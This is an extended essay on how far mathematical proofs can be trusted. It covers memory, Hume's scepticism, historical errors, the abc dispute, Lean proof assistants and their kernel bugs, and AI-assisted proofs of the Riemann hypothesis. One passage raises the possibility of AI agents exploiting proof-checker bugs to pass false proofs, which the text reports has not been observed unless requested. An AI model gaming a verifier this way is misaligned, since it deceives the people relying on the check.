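On page 40 of a proof, a reader comes to a line that relies on a lemma (a minor result proved along the way) from page 3. When she read page 3, she followed the argument and saw that the lemma was true. Now she only remembers that it is true, and she may have forgotten why. René Descartes compared such a deduction to a chain. We know that the last link is connected to the first, although we never see all the links at once and only remember going over each in turn. Burge (1993) notes in *Content Preservation* that Descartes still counted the conclusion as certain, while admitting that long deductions are more open to error than what we see directly.

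Memory seems to threaten the claim that long proofs give a priori justification. People learn from experience how far to trust their memories. If a proof relies on the unstated premise "I remember proving the lemma, and my memory is usually right", then the justification it gives is partly empirical. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm accepted this and denied that anyone who relies on memory in a long proof knows its conclusion a priori.

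Burge answers that memory keeps the lemma available, along with whatever justification the reader had for it on page 3, without adding a premise. On page 40 she reasons from the lemma, which is about numbers, and not from a fact about her own past. Chisholm's position is also hard to confine to long proofs, because even in a two-line argument the reader has to remember the first line while she reads the second. An extra premise about memory would not help, since she would have to remember that too. This is much like the regress in Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise.

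Christensen and Kornblith reply that memory reconstructs beliefs rather than storing them and returning them unchanged, and they think this brings something empirical into every inference. *Memory, anaphora, and content preservation* sides with Burge but accepts that his view needs a mechanism. It suggests that a thought can refer back to an earlier one as a pronoun refers back to a noun, which would carry the content forward without reconstructing it.

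Burge seems to be right about what the reader argues from. But *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* points out a consequence of his view that is harder to accept, which is that the support a remembered step provides doesn't depend on how reliable memory is. Suppose two people read the same proof, and one of them often forgets a condition attached to a lemma. On Burge's view, they have equal warrant until somebody notices her lapses, which would be a defeater. It seems better to say that they have the same kind of support but different amounts of it.

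### How errors accumulate

Suppose a proof has 500 steps, and each has a probability of 0.999 of being right, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are right is

$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

Of 1,000 such proofs, about 606 would be sound and 394 would contain at least one mistake. If three people check every proof, and each catches 80% of the flawed ones and never rejects a sound one, the first leaves 79 flawed proofs undetected, the second 16 and the third 3. About 609 proofs pass all three checks, including the 3 flawed ones, so a proof that passes has about a 0.5% chance of being flawed. In Bayes' rule, passing all three checks has a likelihood ratio of 125, because a sound proof always passes and a flawed one passes only once in 125 times.

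These figures are invented, and the assumptions behind them can fail. Mistakes tend to cluster, for example because somebody who misreads a definition will misuse it every time it appears. If the steps went wrong only in blocks of ten, with a probability of 0.001 for each block, the average step would be as reliable as before, but the whole proof would be right about 95% of the time. Treating the steps as independent can therefore make a proof seem less reliable than it is.

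Treating the checkers as independent makes checking look more reliable than it is. People in the same field have had similar training and tend to skip the same "standard" passages. Suppose that 10% of flawed proofs contain a mistake that nobody in the field would notice, and that each checker catches 89% of the rest, so that each still catches 80% overall. Three checks then leave about 40 flawed proofs among 646, or 6%, which is twelve times as many as if the checkers were independent. A fourth or fifth checker from the same field would make almost no difference.

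The calculation also treats every mistake as fatal. Mathematicians can often repair one, so a theorem is more likely to be true than its first proof is to be flawless. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, questions from Nick Katz, a referee, exposed a gap. Wiles and Richard Taylor fixed it a year later.

### Hume's argument against certainty

The 80% figure is itself someone's estimate and could be wrong. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that doubts like this one eventually destroy all belief.

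Hume says that the rules of mathematics are infallible but the people who apply them are not. A mathematician who has just found a proof doesn't fully trust it. His confidence grows each time he goes over it, grows more when his friends approve, and is greatest when scholars generally agree. Hume concludes that confidence in a proof is only a probability, based on how often such reasoning has gone right in the past. He thinks this is true of even very simple steps. A merchant's long column of figures is a series of additions of two numbers, and if each addition were certain, the total would be certain too, which it is not.

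Hume's argument then becomes a regress. After estimating how reliable he is, the mathematician should remember that he may have made this estimate badly, which weakens his confidence a little. His judgement about the estimate may also be wrong, which weakens his confidence a little more, and so on for ever. Hume says that any finite quantity reduced infinitely many times must shrink to nothing, so in the end no confidence remains.

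That last claim is false. If the first doubt takes away 10% of the mathematician's confidence, the next takes 1% of what is left, the next 0.1%, and so on, he ends up with about 89% of his original confidence. A doubt about an estimate also needn't lower it, because the estimate may be too low as easily as too high. If he thinks he is right 90% of the time, but that the true figure could equally well be 85% or 95%, the chance that he is right is still 90%. Such doubts mostly lower an estimate only when it is close to 100%. Somebody who puts their reliability at 99.9%, but allows a 1% chance that it is really 50%, should be about 99.4% confident.

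Hume didn't expect anyone to give up their beliefs. He thought that nature makes people judge just as it makes them breathe, and that the later doubts are too strained to affect anyone. The philosopher David Stove, whom *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes, ranked the argument among the worst ever to deceive a man of genius. De Pierris, in *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning*, finds the opening stage, about deductive reasoning itself, much more interesting than the regress. The opening stage also holds up better, because even if Burge is right that a proof gives a priori support, a record of past mistakes limits how much of that support anyone should claim.

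### How mathematicians check proofs

Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and first-year students as they read short proofs. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more than the students did, probably to work out the unstated reason why one line follows from another. The mathematicians still sometimes disagreed about whether a proof was valid. In a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument in undergraduate calculus, and their judgments also differed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

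This could mean that mathematicians overlook mistakes, or that they agree about what the argument does but apply different standards to it. The difference between pure and applied mathematicians suggests that standards matter, as does a survey in which 94 mathematicians assessed five arguments (Weber and Czocher 2019, *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*). They disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, and they knew that colleagues might judge these differently. There was a strong consensus that typical proofs by standard methods were valid, but the survey did not measure how often mathematicians would all miss a mistake in such a proof.

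Who wrote a proof also affects how people read it. In interviews for *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments that they thought came from either colleagues or undergraduates, and their verdicts on identical arguments changed with the supposed author. The sample is small, and it may be sensible to assume that a colleague could fill a gap that a student might not have noticed. But that assumption will make mistakes by respected authors the hardest to catch.

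Journals offer less protection against mistaken proofs than outsiders might expect. Fukui cites the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, who thought that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Fukui also cites interviews in which editors said they judge a paper's importance first and its correctness later, without guaranteeing that it is correct. Frans and Kosolosky (2014) argue that the special status of proof doesn't make the published literature highly reliable.

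### Mistakes that lasted

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries always differ. In the hard case, five coloured countries surround an uncoloured one and already use all four colours. Kempe freed a colour by swapping two colours along one connected chain of countries, then swapping another pair along a second chain. Either swap is safe by itself, so a reader who checks the two separately will find nothing wrong. In 1890 Percy Heawood produced a map on which the first swap breaks the barrier that made the second one safe, so two neighbours end up with the same colour.

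Mathematicians had accepted Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years, despite a gap in it. Peter Guthrie Tait published another proof in 1880, which also had a gap. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem with the help of a computer in 1976, so Kempe's readers had held a true belief based on a flawed argument. The argument was still useful, because Heawood adapted it to prove that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken used the same kind of two-colour chains. This supports the claim in *Epistemic Value of Proof* that a proof can be valuable without being formally correct.

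Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, took years to recognize errors in two of his own papers. In 1999 he noticed a mistake in a paper from 1992, and he later found another way to save the result, as Quanta Magazine (2015) reported. By his own account, several groups had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 and used it in their work without noticing the mistake. The other paper, which he wrote with Mikhail Kapranov, claimed something false. Carlos Simpson published an argument against it in 1998, but until 2013 Voevodsky remained sure that the paper was right. He explained that people hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust the author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. The seminar groups were therefore much less independent than the people who checked the calculation.

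### The abc dispute

Kempe's supporters gave way once they saw Heawood's map, but the dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture has gone on for years. The conjecture concerns sums *a* + *b* = *c* of positive whole numbers with no common factor, and it compares *c* with the product of the different primes that divide any of the three. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product, 30, is unusually small compared with 128. The conjecture is that *c* can't outgrow the product by much, in the sense that for any power above 1, *c* stays below a fixed multiple of the product raised to that power.

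Mochizuki, who works in Kyoto, posted a proof of the abc conjecture in 2012 that relied on a large new theory of his own. In March 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week there discussing it with him. They concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that "there is no proof", objecting to one step, Corollary 3.12 of Mochizuki's third paper. His argument relates separate copies of the same mathematical objects, and Scholze and Stix simplified it by treating the copies as identical. They argue that a crucial factor then disappears, leaving an inequality that means roughly that a certain quantity is at least zero, which they call "essentially free of content". Mochizuki couldn't convince them that the simplification was illegitimate.

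In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)*, Mochizuki (2018) replied that Scholze and Stix had offered vague doubts without rigorous proofs. In 2021 his institute's journal, of which he is chief editor, published his papers on the theory after a committee that excluded him approved them. Most observers have had to choose between two parties whose arguments they can't check. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) argues that every assertion by Scholze and Stix is false and that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete.

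Mathematicians usually settle an argument about a step by breaking it into smaller steps until one side gives in. That failed in Kyoto because the two sides couldn't agree which simplified version was still the same step. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) hopes a formal version will resolve the disagreement, but by April 2026 his group had written only skeletal code for the first of five stages.

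In December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture with the company's model Claude. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), he had so far released the statements of the results and said the proofs would follow. Such a proof would settle whether the conjecture is true but not whether Corollary 3.12 follows from what comes before it, just as Appel and Haken's work did not repair Kempe's argument.

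### Why ordinary proofs are as reliable as they are

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that confidence in a theorem comes from a social process. Mathematicians read a proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use the result elsewhere, and a theorem that survives this earns their confidence. The three concluded that formal verification of computer programs could never play the role that proofs play in mathematics, because nobody would want to read and discuss the verifications.

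The social account describes well how mathematicians gain confidence, and it explains why obscure results are riskier than famous ones. But the error in Voevodsky's paper survived seminars and reuse. The account also depends on there being errors for the social process to detect. Heawood prevailed alone against a consensus because he could point to an inference that failed.

Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and logician, thinks such critics are detecting the absence of a derivation. But a single wrong symbol ruins a derivation, and *Accepted proofs* (2023) quotes Avigad's own remark that if people can't reliably check a complete one, giving them less information can hardly make them more confident. In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) responds that mathematical practice makes informal proofs robust. Mathematicians divide a proof into lemmas that people can check separately,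 try it on examples, and look for a second route to the same result. A small slip then does little damage, because a reader who understands the plan can see what the line should have been. These habits would be just as useful if correctness didn't consist of having a derivation, so their success doesn't establish the standard view, but it does explain why multiplying 500 small risks gives too pessimistic an estimate.

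Recent evidence fits this explanation. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues translated the main theorems of 50 papers from this leading journal into a formal language. They list ten slips in the published statements of nine papers, almost all trivial. For example, one theorem about random polynomials is false as printed for polynomials of degree 2. Within seven weeks of the theorems being posted on a public site, other people had submitted computer-checked proofs of 40 of the 50 corrected versions. The sample favours theorems that are easy to state formally, and a new proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that the published proof was sound. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that formalises papers in economics and computation, has found no fatal mistakes, but it has found true theorems with incorrect proofs.

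Readers of a flawed proof may still have been reasonable to believe it. The philosopher Silvia De Toffoli calls an argument a "simil-proof" if it meets the standards of its intended mathematical audience and is accepted by people who have checked its parts, whether or not it contains a hidden mistake. On her account, published in 2021, a simil-proof can justify belief, though that justification can be defeated. Mathematicians who had worked through Kempe's paper in 1885 were therefore justified in believing the four-colour theorem, until Heawood's map defeated that justification.

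## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

Formal derivations are too long and tedious for people to check reliably, but computers can check them easily. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, as the most popular of several proof assistants available to mathematicians.

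### How a proof assistant works

Someone using Lean writes definitions and a statement, then writes the proof as code. The inference about Martha Argerich's concert takes one line:

```
theorem concert (p q : Prop) (today : p) (rule : p → q) : q := rule today
```

Here *p* is "today is the 20th" and *q* is "Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall". The brackets contain the assumptions, which include a proof of *p* called `today` and a proof of "if *p* then *q*" called `rule`. The conclusion, *q*, and its proof follow the brackets. Lean treats a proof of "if *p* then *q*" as a function that turns any proof of *p* into a proof of *q*, so modus ponens is applying `rule` to `today`. If the proof were only `today`, Lean would report an error, because `today` is a proof of *p*, not *q*.

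In longer proofs, authors use commands that search for the routine steps, and Lean expands the result into a fully explicit proof. A small part of the program, the *kernel*, then checks that proof, so a mistake in the search commands does no harm. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on. Most of modern mathematics needs only three standard axioms, and a gap that the author has marked as unfinished appears on the list as an extra one.

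Lean also avoids Russell's paradox because every object in it has a type. Hales explains that this makes it a syntax error even to write down a collection like the one that led to the paradox in Frege's system. New proofs can use anything in Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Computers contributed to famous proofs long before proof assistants were much use in research. Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by first showing that any smallest counterexample would have to contain one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. Their programs then spent more than a thousand hours confirming that none of these arrangements can occur in one, a check that nobody could repeat by hand.

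The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then, a mathematician could survey a proof from beginning to end. The only reason to believe the computer's part of this proof was that a well-made machine had produced a certain output, which Tymoczko regarded as the result of an experiment. He concluded that the theorem was the first that people knew empirically. He compared the case to a story about Martian mathematicians who come to accept theorems just because Simon, a genius among them, says they are true.

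Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check whether it is correct, and that a new way of checking doesn't change what a proof is. Burge's 1998 reply extended his view of testimony to computers. He argued that people can presume a computer's output comes from a rational source even if the computer has no mind, because the rationality can come from its designers. On this view, someone can have a priori warrant for a theorem that a computer has proved, although evidence of a bug would defeat that warrant.

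In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson finished a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of it. Hales then led a project to rebuild the whole proof, including the calculations, in proof assistants. The project took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines of code, and ended in 2014. Georges Gonthier had already completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005.

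The formal versions weaken Tymoczko's objection. In 1976, readers had to trust programs written for a single problem, where an error might never be noticed. The formal proof instead requires trust in a kernel that has checked thousands of unrelated theorems, including many that mathematicians can prove by hand.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a paper

The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture had proofs before anyone formalised them. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026, was formal from the start. It consists of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge also posted a four-page note that describes the mathematics only in fragments. He had drafted a prose version with Claude but chose not to publish it, as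 it ran to more than 250,000 pages (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. If the real part of *s* is greater than 1, then

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except *s* = 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. If so, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

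Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained how to assess such a proof, in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He asks whether the formal statement correctly expresses the intended theorem, whether the code compiles and proves that statement, and whether it passes the kernel's check only by exploiting a bug.

### Does the formal statement say what it should?

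Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The statement is that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*. It fails because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would notice that mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives the example of "every prime greater than 2 is odd", mistranslated to cover only primes equal to 4. No such primes exist, so the formal theorem is true but useless, and the kernel accepts it. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this danger *specification risk*, and only a person who knows what the author meant can rule it out.

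Checking that a formal statement is right can be a lot of work. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest of these. He says by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. The proof is evidence because if one group in the list were defined wrongly, the statement would probably be false and therefore impossible to prove.

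The Riemann hypothesis is much easier to check. Its formal statement takes one line:

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\ s \neq 1 \text{ and } s \text{ is not } -2(n+1) \text{ for any natural number } n, \text{ then } \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Because *n* can be 0, the expression −2(*n* + 1) covers −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns zeta a value at 1, where the function is mathematically undefined.

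The statement was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the statement. The same project proved a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes, which would have been difficult if the project's definitions were wrong.

### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

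Compiling a large proof can take more memory than an ordinary computer has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims until he had seen the code compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files of Alpöge's proof without errors on the day of its release (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof and reported that dozens of people had compiled it and exported the same file. These repetitions guard against a faulty computer or a dishonest report, but not against a bug in Lean, because everybody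 ran the same software.

Code that compiles might still prove a different statement from the intended one, for example if it redefined the zeta function. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement, with Mathlib's definitions. Two independent tools then confirmed that this statement was identical to the one Alpöge had proved. Sutherland also found that the proof's copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte.

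A proof can also rely on an assumption that it shouldn't. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. In Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the company explains the trick:

1. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. Its logical definition, which the kernel uses, gives an empty string if the starting position is far beyond the end of the text.
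2. Programmers had also written a faster, compiled version of the function. In the same situation, it returned the whole original text.
3. Lean allows a proof to run compiled code and to assume that its answer is correct. The "proof" got one answer from the definition and the other from the compiled code, so it could show that an empty string equals one that isn't empty.
4. Everything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

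The kernel was working properly. It had accepted an extra axiom that the compiled answer was right, and anyone who listed the theorem's axioms in Lean would have seen it. The Lean team fixed the mismatch within five days. Alpöge's theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

### Could the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

A list of axioms does not protect against errors in the kernel itself, and Lean's kernel had one in July 2026. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI, that the kernel accepted. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel had failed to check certain parts of a definition, so a meaningless expression hidden there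 could lead to a contradiction. His team had a fix ready an hour after a colleague reported the bug.

The "disproof" also passed a version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. That version was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) used the episode to question the value of independent checkers, saying he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an AI system had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Although these mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than a false proof in circulation, they answer Paulson's doubt about whether a second kernel can help.

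How much a second kernel helps depends on whether it has the same weaknesses as the first. As an invented example, suppose that one claimed proof in 1,000 is correct, and that a kernel accepts every correct proof and one faulty proof in 10,000. Acceptance raises the odds that a proof is correct from 1 to 999 to about 10 to 1. A second kernel with independent errors raises them to about 100,000 to 1. But if half of the faulty proofs that get past the first kernel also get past the second, the odds rise only to about 20 to 1. In a real case, the checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

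Cheating would make shared weaknesses more likely to be exploited, because the cheat would look for them. For this reason, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends stricter checks for both. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

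Joachim Breitner responded to the bugs by building a checker called con-leche, with Claude writing the code. It comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains what must still be trusted. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and Lean's original kernel checked the proof. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also have a bug, so Breitner made a version in another language, con-ron, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

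By the time Alpöge released his proof, therefore, people had several quite different kernels to run on it:

| What ran | Who ran it | When it finished |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, file by file | Sutherland | 20 November |
| nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean | Sutherland | 20 November |
| Lean's own kernel, file by file, and nanoda | Rubinstein | 21 November |
| Two builds of Lean's kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, on a shorter proof | Rubinstein | 26 November |

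The Riemann hypothesis is a theorem, and all of the kernels accepted its proof. The joint statement of 21 November prematurely listed Lean's official kernel among those that had checked the exported proof. Maier found that this run was still going the next morning, although the same kernel had already accepted every file separately. The delay stopped mattering on 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, reduced the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. All six kernels accepted the shorter version after five hours.

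### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The next day it withdrew three of them, about 0.4%, because of a sign error, but this percentage is not an error rate.

The error rate includes only mistakes that somebody happened to notice, and nobody knows how many of the papers anyone had read closely. If readers had checked 60 papers and found three bad ones, the rate among those would be 5%. Measuring it properly would require experts to check a random sample of papers and distinguish faulty proofs from false theorems.

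None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, so a single error rate for all 722 papers would mix two very different groups, those with Lean code and those without. About 45% of the papers had some Lean code, but that doesn't make all of their main results certain. Buzzard writes that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard had no reason to think the rest would fail his tests, but in November nobody had yet run them systematically.

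### Proof, instrument or testimony

Nobody has read all 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof, so nobody has the kind of justification that Euclid's proof about primes gives its readers. Alpöge himself writes that he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument. Burge's defence of memory doesn't help here, because no reader ever followed the early steps, so memory has no earlier justification to preserve.

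Sutherland's grounds are more like an instrument reading. He ran programs he had reason to think reliable and saw that they accepted the proof. If he learned that he had hallucinated the output, those runs would give him no reason to believe the theorem, so by Christensen and Kornblith's test, what he saw was part of his evidence. Tymoczko seems to have been right about people in Sutherland's position, but someone who follows a readable proof in a few years' time will have a different kind of grounds.

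Burge could reply that seeing the output only enabled Sutherland to understand a message, which he was entitled to believe by default. On this view, the Collatz bug was a defeater for anyone who relied on one kernel, and the repairs removed it and restored the original warrant. But this poorly describes how mathematicians behaved in November. Their confidence grew with each additional kernel and depended on how the kernels had been built and how they had performed before, which is much how people treat thermometers.

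Con-leche is a more complicated case because part of the support for it is a proof. Someone who worked through that proof would need experience only to know that a computer had run the program correctly. But most people who trust con-leche haven't worked through the proof. They rely on Lean's kernel accepting it, which is a reading from the same instrument that con-leche is supposed to back up.

Nearly everyone else who believes the theorem relies on testimony, usually a report that the checks succeeded. This testimony is unusually easy to test. Sutherland posted the exported proof with the commands for checking it, and con-leche can verify the proof in under four minutes on a machine with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory, so someone would have exposed a false report within a day.

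A computer check can give stronger grounds for believing a theorem than a mathematician gets from reading a long proof. For years, seminar groups that studied Voevodsky's paper missed its mistake, partly because people trusted him. A proof assistant's kernel checks every step in the same way, whoever wrote the proof.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

People who understand why a theorem is true can usually say what the proof depends on, rebuild the argument from its plan, and adapt it to other problems, as Heawood did with Kempe's flawed argument.

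A computer can check a proof that nobody fully understands. Maier wrote in late November that nobody, Alpöge included, could explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from end to end. People did know roughly where its main idea came from. Sergei Stepanov's method proves a related result about curves using polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point, and Alpöge credits Claude with finding a way to imitate this for the ordinary zeta function. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with several AI models, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but proves none of them outright.

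After finishing an extremely complicated proof, Peter Scholze wasn't certain that it was correct, so he asked Buzzard whether Lean could check it, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections and simplified it without fully understanding it, according to slides from Lean (2026). Scholze understood his argument better than anyone, but he still needed the computer to remove his doubts.

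Understanding also helps readers of ordinary proofs catch mistakes. When a kernel checks a proof, readers do not need to understand its steps for this purpose, but somebody still has to understand the definitions to know what the kernel has checked.

Mathematicians disagree about how fast to formalise mathematics. Some want to formalise all of it as soon as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support the aim but warn that a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

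The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explained its new rules for 2027 by saying that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but they may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. In November the public list had 1,665 entries. The video tests whether any of the authors knows why a theorem follows from its axioms, since a proof assistant can check only that it does.

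## Evidence for mathematical claims without a proof

Mathematicians often believe a theorem for decades before anyone proves it, and they have reasons for holding some conjectures much more firmly than others. On the received view, such beliefs have no standing, because mathematicians establish a claim only by deriving it from axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* attributes this view to Descartes and to Frege, who thought mathematicians should prefer a proof, wherever one is possible, to any number of confirming instances.

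### Pólya's patterns

In 1735 Leonhard Euler worked out that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ⋯ equals π²/6. He treated a function with infinitely many roots as if it were an ordinary polynomial. Nobody had shown that this was legitimate, so he looked for other reasons to trust the answer. He had already calculated the sum as 1.644934, and π²/6 begins with the same digits. The same method also gave π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ⋯, which Gottfried Leibniz had already found by a different method.

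The mathematician George Pólya retold this story in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), where he collected patterns of reasoning that fall short of proof. The basic pattern is that if *A* implies *B*, and *B* turns out to be true, *A* becomes more credible. *A* gains more credibility if *B* would otherwise have been surprising, or is unlike the consequences already checked. *A* also becomes more credible when somebody proves a similar claim, and less credible when a claim that would have implied it turns out to be false.

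Bayes' rule shows why the basic pattern works. If *A* implies *B*, the probability of *B* given *A* is 1, so the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{1}{P(B \mid \text{not-}A)}$$

If an unsound method were equally likely to produce any set of six decimals, the likelihood ratio for Euler's match would be about a million. Verifying a consequence that would probably hold even if the conjecture were false has a ratio close to 1, so it adds little support. Likewise, a failed search for a counterexample is strong evidence only if the search would probably have found one if it existed. Pólya thought his patterns of plausible inference determine only whether confidence should rise or fall, and that the size of the change depends on what else a person knows.

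The most common evidence for an unproved mathematical claim comes from checking cases. Baker (2008), in *Experimental Mathematics*, proposes that calculating instances of a general hypothesis is what makes mathematics experimental. A year earlier, Baker had argued that these instances are a biased sample, because the numbers anyone can check are all small and almost all numbers are larger.

A heuristic model can sometimes answer this objection. Goldbach's conjecture, a case study in Paseau's (2023) *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. There are 250,000 ways to write a million as the sum of two odd numbers, and near a million about one odd number in seven is prime. If primes were scattered at random, about 250,000/49, or 5,100, of those pairs would consist of two primes. The true number is 5,402. The expected number of prime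 pairs grows as the even numbers get larger, so an exception would most probably be small, and by 2013 computers had checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding one. In this case the bias towards small numbers makes the evidence stronger.

### The Riemann hypothesis before its proof

Before November 2026, most of Pólya's patterns supported the Riemann hypothesis. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the numerical checks, from 15 zeros in 1903 to 1.5 billion in 1986, and calls the modern checks "overwhelming evidence".

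Platt and Trudgian (2020), in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to $3 \cdot 10^{12}$*, checked the lowest 12,363,153,437,138 zeros above the real axis. Along the line where the hypothesis puts the zeros, a rescaled version of the zeta function takes only real values, so there must be a zero wherever it changes sign. They counted the sign changes, then used a method of Alan Turing's to confirm that the count matched the total number of zeros up to that height, so none could lie off the line. Their programs tracked rounding errors, which earlier record-holders had not clearly done, and ran for 7.5 million core-hours.

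Besides counts of zeros, the Riemann hypothesis had support from proofs of related results. André Weil proved a counterpart of the hypothesis for curves in the 1940s. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the critical line, and Brian Conrey proved in 1989 that at least two-fifths of the nontrivial zeros do.

J. E. Littlewood wrote in 1962 that he believed the Riemann hypothesis was false. He had good reason to distrust numerical evidence. In 1914 he had proved that li(*x*), a standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x*, switches between too high and too low infinitely often, yet Platt and Trudgian report that it is too high for every *x* from 2 to 10¹⁹.

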